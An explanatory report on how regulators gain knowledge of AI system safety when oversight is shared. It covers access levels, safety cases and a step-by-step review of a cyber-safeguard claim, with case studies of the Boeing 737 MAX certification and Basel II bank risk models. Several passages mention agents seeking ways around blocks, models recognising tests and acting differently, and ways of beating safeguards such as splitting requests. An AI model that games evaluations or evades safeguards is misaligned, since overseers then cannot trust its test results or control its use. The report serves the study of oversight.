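# What regulators know about the safety of AI systems when oversight is shared among many bodies

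## What an overseer of AI has to know

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking that AI systems are safe enough to build and use, and stepping in when they are not. Several kinds of body share this work. Government offices apply the laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Sector regulators, such as those for banking or medicine, watch how firms in their field use AI. Public testing institutes examine some models, private auditors check some companies, and the developers run their own safety tests. This is an example of distributed oversight, in which several public and private bodies each supervise part of a technology's risk and none is responsible for all of it.

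When a single agency approves products, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medical devices, its reviewers can ask for missing information before they approve one. The FDA can also recall a device after it goes on sale. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) counts more than 1,250 devices with AI in them that the FDA had authorised by early 2025, none of which used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. So at that date, the best-known approving agency had approved many narrow AI systems but none of the kind that frontier developers build.

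When oversight is shared among many bodies, no one has all the information about an AI system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a survey of auditing methods, points out that developers and outsiders each lack information the other has. A developer's own teams have the deepest knowledge of the system, but outside researchers and users often notice behaviour in real use that never appeared in a controlled test.

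### Engler's proposal of 2023

American oversight of AI was already split among many federal agencies when Alex Engler wrote about it for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. His paper *The EU and US diverge on AI regulation* describes many of these agencies adapting to AI without new legal powers. *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*, his plan for making this arrangement work, would keep the agencies and give them two tools.

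One was the administrative subpoena, an order that lets an agency compel testimony and documents, and that would here also cover data, code and models. The other was a new legal label for "critical" algorithmic systems. To apply it to software that screens job applicants, for example, an agency would have to show that the software could harm people's access to work or essential services, that it reached enough people (over a quarter of an affected group, or a fixed number that Engler put at perhaps 500,000), and that hiring already fell under the agency's authority. The agency could then set binding rules on things like accuracy, testing and record-keeping.

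Engler listed what many agencies lacked:

- the authority to make companies keep their data, code, models and technical documentation
- the authority to subpoena that material
- the technical ability to audit the systems
- the legal authority to set rules for their use

Congress can grant three of these by passing a law, and Engler's plan would have done so. The ability to audit depends on having skilled staff. Engler acknowledges that his plan doesn't solve this, and suggests pairing it with more funding, hiring programmes and a shared pool of experts.

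Engler also argued against giving all AI oversight to one new agency. A hiring or lending decision mixes human judgement with software, so the new agency and the existing regulator would end up disputing the same decision, and the new agency would know less about jobs or credit. The argument is good for the software Engler had in mind but weaker for a general-purpose model, which a bank, a hospital and a hacker can all use. Understanding lending doesn't tell a supervisor whether the model can write malware, a question that belongs to no single sector. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* (2025) still favours leaving existing agencies in charge of their fields, but wants them to have more in-house staff who understand the architecture of leading systems.

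### The safety-relevant properties

Such staff would need to find out an AI system's safety-relevant properties. These are facts about the system, or about how people train, guard and use it, that change how likely it is to cause serious harm. Six matter most here.

- Capabilities are what a model can do when someone makes it try, such as finding an unknown flaw in a piece of software and writing code to exploit it.
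- Propensities are what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for it. An agent (a model that carries out tasks through software tools) may look for a way around a block instead of stopping to ask.
- Safeguards are the measures that prevent or detect harmful behaviour: refusals, filters, isolated test environments, monitors. The property that counts is their strength, meaning how much effort it takes to beat them.
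- Security covers how hard it is for a thief or a disloyal employee to copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model what it is.
- Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model inside the company, often before public release.
- Incident history is the record of what has already gone wrong, including the near misses.

Capabilities get most of the attention, but the law can leave an overseer unaware of internal use and incidents. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, and finds gaps that may limit oversight of internal use. It is unclear whether a duty that begins when a company places a model on the market applies to a model used only inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* states that OpenAI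 did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and suggests that legal uncertainty about the scope of the EU's reporting duty may be part of the reason.

### Facts the developer has, and facts nobody has

Frontier developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, an example of what economists call information asymmetry. The obvious remedy is to require developers to disclose what they know. How well this works depends on why the regulator lacks the information, and Rost offers the most useful classification of the reasons.

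Some American courts use COMPAS, a statistical tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if they saw it, so an order to disclose it would fix the problem. More documents would not help the FDA much, because its staff can review any one AI device but its shrinking workforce struggles to keep up with all of them. Frontier models are harder still to oversee because some of them recognise tests and behave differently, so an evaluator with every weight and training log may still be unable to say what the model will do in ordinary use. Under voluntary commitments, the developer also picks the standard, runs the evaluation and interprets the result, with no outside evaluator to disagree.

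Rost goes a bit too far in concluding that disclosure stops working for the frontier cases. A developer's records might show how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test, and a reviewer who has those records can at least give the test result less weight. Rost's ratings are also one person's judgement of six cases, as he says, and he cannot separate the effect of capable models from the effect of weak institutions. But the underlying distinction between facts that only some people have and facts that nobody has holds up. Disclosure can share only the first kind, and nobody yet has a method for proving that a dangerous capability is absent.

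### Understanding, testing, and knowing where the test fails

An overseer can know a safety claim at three levels. For example, a developer might say that its model refuses 99% of requests for malware. Understanding the claim means knowing to ask which requests were tested and whether the tester asked once or fifty times. Being able to test it means having the staff, tools and permission to write new requests and run them. Knowing where the test fails means recognizing that the figure could fall sharply if the same requests were made in another language or split into ten innocent-looking pieces.

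Different people often have the different levels of knowledge. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) studies regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under supervision. According to the paper, the national authorities that apply the EU's AI Act have limited or no technical expertise in assessing AI, depending on the country. The authorities know the law, outside technical experts set up the tests, and the company knows its own system. The three have to work out together what the results mean.

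Knowledge of a test's limits also becomes outdated. The AI Act measures model evaluations against the "state of the art", and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that regulators will struggle to enforce this standard without timely information on what agents can currently do. Periodic reports satisfy most of the Act's updating duties but may not provide that information in time.

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, have spent two decades studying how much an outsider, such as an official, can learn about a field by talking to its specialists. *Expertise revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to hold a technical conversation at the specialists' level without being able to do their work. Someone who talks with specialists for long enough can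 acquire interactional expertise.

The term came out of Collins's years among gravitational-wave physicists. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Collins is no physicist, but he maintained that Barish did not understand the noise in a 40-metre prototype well enough to build the big machines with confidence. He had the argument from a disaffected LIGO scientist, and he could keep it going against the director. (LIGO went ahead, and in 2015 an upgraded version of the machines detected gravitational waves. Holding one's own in the conversation is a different thing from being right.)

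Collins and Evans conjecture that a person with only interactional expertise could in principle pass for a practitioner in any test of language alone. They also think such a person's understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. If they are right, an AI regulator would not need staff who can train a frontier model in order to judge a developer's argument about one.

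The theory has conditions, though, that AI regulators in 2026 are badly placed to meet. Fluency takes long immersion, and Collins and Evans suspect that it decays without steady contact with people who do the work. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel points out that most of those people in AI work for the regulated companies. An official who talks only to them will hear the company's account of its own tests, whereas Collins had a dissenter to talk to. Conversation also never teaches the practice itself, so somebody still has to be able to run the tests.

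### What each kind of access can show

Even skilled evaluators need access to the system they are examining. Black-box access only lets them send a model inputs and see its outputs. Such testing can prove that a model has a dangerous capability, because one working exploit is enough, but it cannot prove that the model lacks one. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs, so the result depends on which techniques the evaluator uses to elicit a capability.

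White-box access is permission to examine a model's internal workings, such as its weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, but papers define it differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* includes the probabilities behind each word of output, some internal states, the responses of safety filters, and the right to fine-tune the model (train it further on the evaluator's own data). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses the term for access to logs, standing instructions and records of an agent's actions, but not to the model's internals. Because these definitions barely overlap, a regulator promised "grey-box access" should get a written list of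 what it includes.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data and the developer's internal test results. Employee-like access goes further and gives outsiders roughly the same access to internal tools, records and staff as the developer's own risk staff have. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company for an extended period, would normally need employee-like access.

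| Access | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Capabilities that testers manage to draw out; safeguards that break under their attacks | Capabilities nobody drew out; everything about the company |
| Grey-box, model side | Capabilities once fine-tuning has removed refusals; how the filters respond to an attack | Security, internal deployment, incident history |
| Grey-box, deployment side | What agents did in real use, including propensities and incidents | Why the model did it; use outside the logs |
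| White-box | Possible signs of hidden abilities or of test recognition, as far as current methods can read them | Security, internal deployment, incident history |
| Outside-the-box | How the developer trained and tested the model, including unpublished results | Whatever those files leave out |
| Employee-like | Security, internal deployment, incident history, disagreements among staff | What the developer does not know either |

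Three of the six properties are facts about a company, and no amount of access to the model will uncover them. Debates that focus only on whether access should be black-, grey- or white-box miss this. Outsiders seldom get extensive access to the model anyway. In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* described third-party access as often black-box only and dependent on the developer's discretion. Public authorities may have no more than that even after an incident, since the typical black-box investigator in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* is an outside regulator or response team that arrives afterwards.

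### Three ways to deal with not knowing

A regulator that doesn't know enough can build its own expertise, delegate the checking, or require the developer to prove that the system is safe. Most arrangements combine these approaches.

Building expertise takes time, and companies pay specialists more than regulators do. Von Knebel reviews the usual methods, including sandboxes, advisory councils and secondments, in which specialists move temporarily between industry and government. A sandbox can cost six figures to run, and a specialist on secondment may act with a future employer in mind. He warns that schemes which bring in knowledge without building any inside the regulator may leave it more dependent on outsiders than before. The regulator also needs enough expertise at the outset to recognize which candidates are competent and which are only confident.

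A regulator can delegate part of the checking to an auditor, a certifier, or even a unit of the manufacturer. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments require companies to buy oversight from private regulators. Testing is easy to delegate, but the regulator still has to know where the test fails, because otherwise it can't tell a thorough audit from a shallow one with the same conclusion. It also has to know what access the auditor had, who paid for the audit, and what the auditor didn't look at.

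The third method is the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The developer states a top-level claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches test results or other evidence to each. The regulator looks for weaknesses in the argument, and a developer who fails to convince the regulator has to do more work or go without permission.

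*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a good reason for working this way, though its subject is the wider choice between broad principles and detailed rules. It assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that such regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. It recommends starting with high-level principles, overseeing compliance closely, and urgently building up regulatory capacity. Regulators still need that capacity when they rely on safety cases, because the developer chooses the evidence. A company can bury the regulator in complex material or share only a selection of what it has, which von Knebel calls information capture. The regulator therefore has to notice which claims a safety case leaves out, which is probably harder than checking the claims it makes.

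Rost observes that a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding its architecture, but someone still has to know when to give the order.

### One claim, step by step

Suppose a safety case contains the claim "this model's safeguards stop it from helping with a serious cyberattack". To accept or reject it, a reviewer would have to work through something like this.

1. Pin down the words. Is "serious" an attack on a hospital network, or any theft of passwords? Does "helping" include explaining a published flaw that a search engine would also turn up? The reviewer needs to know how attackers work and what they can already do without the model.
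2. Find out what the model can do with the safeguards off. If it is useless for serious attacks anyway, the safeguards hardly matter. This takes a version without refusals or filters, and testers good enough to get the most out of it. A weak tester will report a weak model.
3. Learn what each safeguard does. There may be trained refusals, a filter on inputs and outputs, and monitoring that leads to account bans. A black-box tester may see only that a request failed. If one filter did all the work, one trick that beats the filter opens everything.
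4. Ask who gets a version with fewer safeguards. Security firms might, and the developer's own engineers might. Internal records show this, and the public product does not.
5. Attack the safeguards. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance *p* of success, the probability of that clean result would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops below 5% once *p* passes about 0.3%. So the test gives decent evidence against success rates above 0.3% and says little about lower ones. At 0.3%, an attacker who tries 10,000 times gets through about 30 times. The sum also assumes that attackers try the same sorts of thing as the testers did, when in reality they go looking for whatever the testers missed.
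6. Check that the test matches real use. The company may have changed the model or its filters since, and the model may have recognised the test. The reviewer needs to know which checkpoint (a saved version of the model) the testers had and which one is on sale.
7. Look for ways around the safeguards altogether. A thief who copies the weights does not have to run the company's filters. The claim therefore leans on the company's security, which a test of the model cannot measure.
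8. Read the incident history. Has anyone got through already? Who noticed, and how long did the repair take?
9. Decide how much failure is tolerable, for which uses, and what new fact would reopen the question. Testers can inform this decision, but it belongs to the body with the legal authority to say yes or no.

A reviewer with ordinary black-box access can do the first step and much of the fifth. That may be enough to reject the claim if an attack gets through, but it is never enough to accept it.

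Each of the eight cases that follow, two from aviation and banking and six from AI, comes down to the same four questions:

- Who had to decide?
- What did they need to know?
- What did they know?
- What access gave them that knowledge, or would have given it?

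## Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that relied on the manufacturer's engineers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX operating as Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia. On 10 March 2019, another, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. Investigators suspected that flight-control software had pushed each plane's nose down in response to readings from a single faulty sensor, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*.

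The FAA had to decide whether the aircraft was safe and how much training pilots would need before flying it. Both decisions required knowing what that software could do. Most of what the FAA knew came from Boeing, whose employees also did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf.

### How the FAA delegates

US law allows the FAA to delegate the examination, testing and inspection that a certificate requires to a qualified private person. With large manufacturers, the FAA does this through Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which makes a unit inside the company a delegated body, an organisation outside the regulator that does part of the regulator's checking. The manufacturer writes certification plans, which set out how it will show that each part of the aircraft meets the regulations. The FAA keeps some of the checking and delegates the rest to the unit. For the delegated work,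 an engineer employed by Boeing reads Boeing's analyses and signs, on behalf of the FAA, that the design complies.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives the most detailed technical account of how delegation worked on the MAX. The FAA had asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine the certification of the flight controls, and they spent two weeks going through Boeing's compliance files. They point out that most of the world's aviation authorities delegate because doing so gives them a pool of expertise to draw on.

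Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, only 6 of them senior. The office had to approve the work the FAA had not delegated and also audit Boeing's unit, across five aircraft families, with two technical staff for each. The ratio alone is weak evidence of a problem, since delegation is meant to shift most of the work to someone else. The reviewers also found that some of the FAA's engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the MAX, which is more worrying.

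Boeing's share of the work also grew. The reviewers put it at about 40% of the certification plans at the start, while Negroni, in *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max*, reads the charts in a certification timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020) as showing one third. Three years later the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 plans, and by March 2017 all 91, as The Columbian reported from the timeline. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* gives a matching figure of 87% for 2016. The 79 delegated plans included those for the flight controls and the stabiliser, which covered the software behind the crashes.

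### What MCAS did

That software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how it flew. Boeing added MCAS to keep handling consistent with older models, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When the sensor showed a high angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

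Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During test flights the company found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and in 2016 it extended MCAS to correct this. Press reports put the limit for one activation at 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement in the early design and 2.5 degrees in the final one. The larger figure is plausible because the Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a rate of 0.27 degrees per second, at which 2.5 degrees takes a little over nine seconds. MCAS could also start again after the pilots had corrected it. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the redesigned aircraft, it listed the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

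Boeing's safety argument had weaknesses that a well-informed reviewer could have found on paper, including its assumption about how fast pilots react. Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise a false activation within one second and respond within another three. In those four seconds the stabiliser would move 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees, which the pilot should be able to overcome. But the four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The reviewers found no study to support the figure, and a NASA study of airline pilots had measured much longer times even for failures the pilots expected. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a test in which a Boeing pilot took about ten seconds to respond, long enough for the stabiliser to move the full 2.5 degrees,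 and judged the result catastrophic.

The failure calculation was also generous. For a failure classed as "hazardous", the analysis had to show a probability of no more than one in ten million (10⁻⁷). It multiplied the chance that the system would fail by 10⁻³, the chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope (its range of speeds, loads and altitudes) at the time. The system could then meet the requirement with a failure chance of one in ten thousand, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The reviewers object that this is not a standard approach, and that the 10⁻³ comes from guidance for choosing test flights, where it serves a different purpose.

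Certification of a modified aircraft covers whatever the manufacturer has changed and anything the change affects, but not parts that the change merely relies on. MCAS relied on the angle-of-attack sensors, which were the same as on the previous 737 and were not affected by MCAS. Its dependence on them, the most dangerous connection in the design, therefore fell outside the normal scope of the review.

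### Who knew that MCAS had grown

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS early but gave it little prominence. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that MCAS took up two lines of text in 482 slides at a briefing in May 2012, where Boeing presented it as a minor modification that worked only at higher speeds. By 2013 the company had decided to keep describing it as a change to existing controls, which suited its aim of minimizing new pilot training, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. The FAA concentrated on systems it considered high-risk, such as the engines, the landing gear and the fly-by-wire spoilers (electronically controlled panels on the wings), AIN (2020) reported.

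When MCAS became more powerful in 2016, some people found out and others didn't.

- Boeing's engineers made the change. The company's chief project engineer nevertheless approved MCAS without fully understanding it, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded.
- Boeing's authorised representatives, the engineers in the ODA unit, took over the system safety documents for MCAS partway through the project. Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard analyses to match the new design, so a representative could be checking a description of the old one.
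- FAA test pilots knew by the summer of 2016, according to Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.
- FAA certification engineers did not know. Boeing sent the agency no documents detailing the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Its formal safety assessments of MCAS reached the FAA in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year process. FAA managers told the Inspector General that this timing "isn't unusual".
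- The FAA's pilot-training evaluators did not know either, as they told the Inspector General, Courthouse News reported. Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, had got all mention of MCAS taken out of the flight manual.
- Airlines and their pilots knew least. The House investigators accused Boeing of concealing the existence of MCAS from pilots, as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported. Lion Air had wanted simulator training for its pilots before they flew the MAX, and Boeing talked it out of the idea, sources told the Los Angeles Times.

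While FAA test pilots were flying with the stronger MCAS, their colleagues were deciding on pilot training without knowing that MCAS had been strengthened. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but that the information had gone in fragments to disconnected groups. Many of the certification documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was spread over several of them. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, while the assumptions behind the assessment stayed in Boeing's internal files.

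The reviewers believe that FAA engineers would have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser if they had known the details. They think the paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to pull the nose up. The reviewers were judging in hindsight, though several of them do this kind of work professionally.

Stronger access rights would not have helped much here. An agency that can withhold a certificate can ask for almost any document, but it has to know which one to ask for. With a single up-to-date description of MCAS, the FAA's engineers would have known where to look. A phone call from a worried Boeing representative might also have helped them, but Boeing's procedures discouraged such calls. Representatives had to try to settle a problem inside the unit first. Direct contact with the FAA was for technical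 questions about an already documented way of showing compliance, and the representative then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on the representatives.

### Was delegation the mistake?

The best argument for delegation is aviation's safety record. When the reviewers wrote, the five-year worldwide average was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. In the 20 years before 2018, US commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95%, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee. The FAA was delegating work to manufacturers throughout. Engines, pilot training and air traffic control were also improving, so the record doesn't isolate the effect of delegation, but it makes it hard to argue that delegation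 is reckless in itself.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review also concludes that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is engaged enough. But on the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher. After gathering an estimated 600,000 pages of records, its staff blamed "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to supervise. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan. Two senior Republicans had already argued, in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), that the FAA had followed its process but relied on assumptions that now needed re-evaluating. The two sides disagreed less than it seems, because the committee's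 staff also objected to the rules themselves. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft had complied with the regulations, and the staff saw that as the problem, since the aircraft had crashed twice in five months.

The Department of Transportation OIG also found in its 2021 audit that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the ODA structure did not give Boeing's representatives enough independence. Gates highlights the audit's finding that the FAA relies on the manufacturer to tell it which changes are significant.

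This reliance looks like the root of the failure. A regulator is supposed to keep the dangerous items and delegate the routine ones. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but then delegated them to Boeing's unit at a time when it was relying on Boeing's description of MCAS as a minor feature. Keeping them might not have saved lives, because the certification documents didn't show what fed signals into MCAS or how far it could move the stabiliser. The agency needed people with the time and experience to question whether MCAS was minor. The reviewers believe that real FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

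A regulator can run its own tests and still not be independent. After the crashes, the FAA used a simulator to measure how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Senate Commerce Committee staff, whose investigation began with whistleblower disclosures, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

### The 2020 reform act and Boeing's authority since

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Several provisions address how MCAS was certified. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate safety-critical flight controls without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail. The FAA must approve the people who join a manufacturer's ODA unit, and supervisors who interfere with their work can face civil penalties.

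The FAA has been slower to fix its own rules and procedures. It agreed to all 14 recommendations in the 2021 audit, but in June 2026, more than seven years after the second crash, the Department of Transportation OIG still listed two as open. Both bear directly on what went wrong with MCAS. One is to update the rule on modified aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs. The other is to improve written procedures and records in the group that evaluates pilot training.

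On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that hold the plug in place, and that Boeing had no record of their removal. Because the paperwork did not show the problem, a regulator would have needed someone to look at the aircraft before workers closed up the cabin wall, though not someone with expertise in flight-control software.

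FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the expert panel's final report, came out seven weeks after the accident, but the reform act had ordered the review before then. That September, the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations in a statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The panel directed 44 of them to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both, so most of the corrective work fell to Boeing, while the FAA tracked whether the company completed it.

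Boeing kept its delegated role. In 2025 the FAA renewed the company's ODA for another three years. That September it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAXs, which the agency had taken over in 2019. Boeing and the FAA were to issue the certificates in alternating weeks.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI regulator can become dependent on a developer in the same way. If the developer decides which changes to a model are big enough to report, the regulator may keep relying on an evaluation of an earlier checkpoint, as the FAA relied on a description of an earlier, weaker version of MCAS. The regulator can also split knowledge among its own offices. One office may know what a model can do in a cybersecurity test while another assesses its use in hospitals, and both may fail to notice that the developer has since changed the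 model.

The ODA unit also has a possible counterpart in AI companies. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe how a team inside an AI developer could check the company's safety controls and report to its board. They explain that an in-house team exposes fewer secrets than outside auditors would but raises more doubts about independence. Boeing's experience suggests that such a team should be able to call the regulator without telling its managers. The parallel is loose, though, because the team they describe would not sign anything on a regulator's behalf.

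The differences in the evidence are bigger. An aircraft engineer knows many of the ways a stabiliser can fail and can attach a probability to them. The probability for MCAS rested on a bad assumption, but other engineers could check the number and find the mistake. AI has no accepted equivalent of "one in ten million". Gomez and colleagues describe standards and evaluation methods for frontier AI as still at an early stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance and considers the top two not yet feasible, including the one at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer. Unlike a stabiliser, an AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

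The MAX took nearly five years to certify. Major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, so about 15 would come out in that time. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. Gomez and colleagues expect checks on models to go out of date fastest and checks on governance to last longest. If they are right, a lasting approval would make more sense for an AI company's procedures, such as how it records changes and who can stop a release, than for any one model.

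The FAA also had powers that most AI overseers lack. Boeing needed the agency's approval to sell the MAX to airlines as a certified aircraft, and the FAA grounded it in the United States three days after the second crash. A private auditor of an AI developer can refuse to sign a report, but can't stop the company from running the model.

Still, aviation's established standards were least useful where MCAS was new. The regulations were not written for a stabiliser that changed how the controls felt to the pilot, and the three-second reaction time assumed for pilots came from guidance written in the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The FAA faced this problem in one function of one aircraft, but an AI regulator could face it with every major release.

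## Bank supervisors and the banks' own risk models

A bank funds its loans partly with money it owes, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money. When borrowers fail to repay, shareholders lose money before depositors do. A bank supervisor has to decide how much capital is enough. That depends on how risky the loans are, and the bank knows its borrowers far better than the supervisor does.

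Since 2007, large banks in many countries have been able to calculate the risk of their loans with their own models, once the supervisor approves the models. The supervisor then relies on the bank's account of its own loans, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS. But borrowers default every year, far more often than airliners crash, so the supervisor can compare the bank's predictions with actual defaults.

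### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, started with simple rules. Its 1988 agreement, Basel I, sorted a bank's assets into groups and gave each group a fixed risk weight between 0 and 100%. Critics soon pointed out that a bank could pick the riskiest assets in a group, which earned more but needed no extra capital.

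Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks choose between two ways of setting risk weights for loans. Under the standard approach, most loans to companies kept a fixed weight of 100%. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the weight depended on the bank's own estimates, above all the probability of default, the chance that a borrower fails to pay within the next year. Banks needed "explicit supervisory approval" to use these estimates (*An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions*, Basel Committee, 2005). In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years. After approval, it had to validate the model every year.

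The Committee wrote the formula that turns the estimate into a capital requirement. The formula could be applied, for example, to a €100 million loan to a large company, with a maturity of two and a half years and a reported default probability of 1%.

1. The formula converts the 1% into the default rate to expect in a very bad year, one so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. This comes to about 14%.
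2. In the simpler version of the approach, the bank assumes that it loses 45% of the loan if the company defaults. The bad-year loss is then 14% × 45% = 6.3% of the loan.
3. The bank subtracts the average loss, 1% × 45% = 0.45%, because it should cover ordinary losses from its income and provisions. That leaves about 5.9%.
4. An adjustment for the length of the loan raises this to about 7.4%, so the bank needs €7.4 million of capital.

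Supervisors usually express the result as a risk weight, and the required capital is 8% of the weighted amount. Under the weights in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a copy of an annex to the Basel II rules, the same loan requires much less capital if the bank reports a lower probability of default.

| Reported probability of default | Risk weight | Capital for a €100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
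| 1.00% | 92.32% | €7.39 million |
| 0.50% | 69.61% | €5.57 million |
| 0.10% | 29.65% | €2.37 million |
| 0.05% | 19.65% | €1.57 million |

Under the standard approach, the loan would need €8 million of capital whatever the bank thought of the company. If a bank uses its own model and reports a 0.5% probability of default when the true figure is 1%, it needs about a quarter less capital than if it had reported the true figure.

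A supervisor would struggle to catch this from one year's results. Suppose the bank has 100 such borrowers and they default independently. The chance of a year with no defaults is 0.99^100, or about 37%, if the true probability is 1%, and about 61% if it is 0.5%. A year without defaults is therefore weak evidence for either number. In reality defaults cluster in recessions, so the supervisor would have to wait even longer to be sure.

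### German banks reported less risk when it saved them capital

The best evidence on what banks did with this freedom comes from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022. The paper uses quarterly data on loans of €1.5 million or more from the credit register of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Of the 1,603 German banks in the sample, 45 adopted the internal ratings-based approach, and those 45 made about half the loans.

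Supervisors approved the banks' models one portfolio at a time, over several years, and the banks also reported default probabilities for the portfolios still awaiting approval. So a company might have borrowed from two of these banks, one whose capital requirement already depended on its estimate and another whose requirement did not yet. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year.

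For the same company in the same year, risk estimates that determined capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. Correcting a typical low estimate would have raised the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Averages for all loans from 2008 to 2012 show that the lower estimates were the inaccurate ones.

| Loans made by the 45 banks | Reported probability of default | Actual default rate | Average interest rate |
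|---|---|---|---|
| Model already set the capital | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Model still awaiting approval | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

The gap was widest among the loans that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest reported default probabilities, banks reported an average of 0.06%, but about 0.53% defaulted, almost ten times as many. A small reduction in the estimate also saves the most capital on these loans. In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Most of that increase comes from the loans that looked safest.

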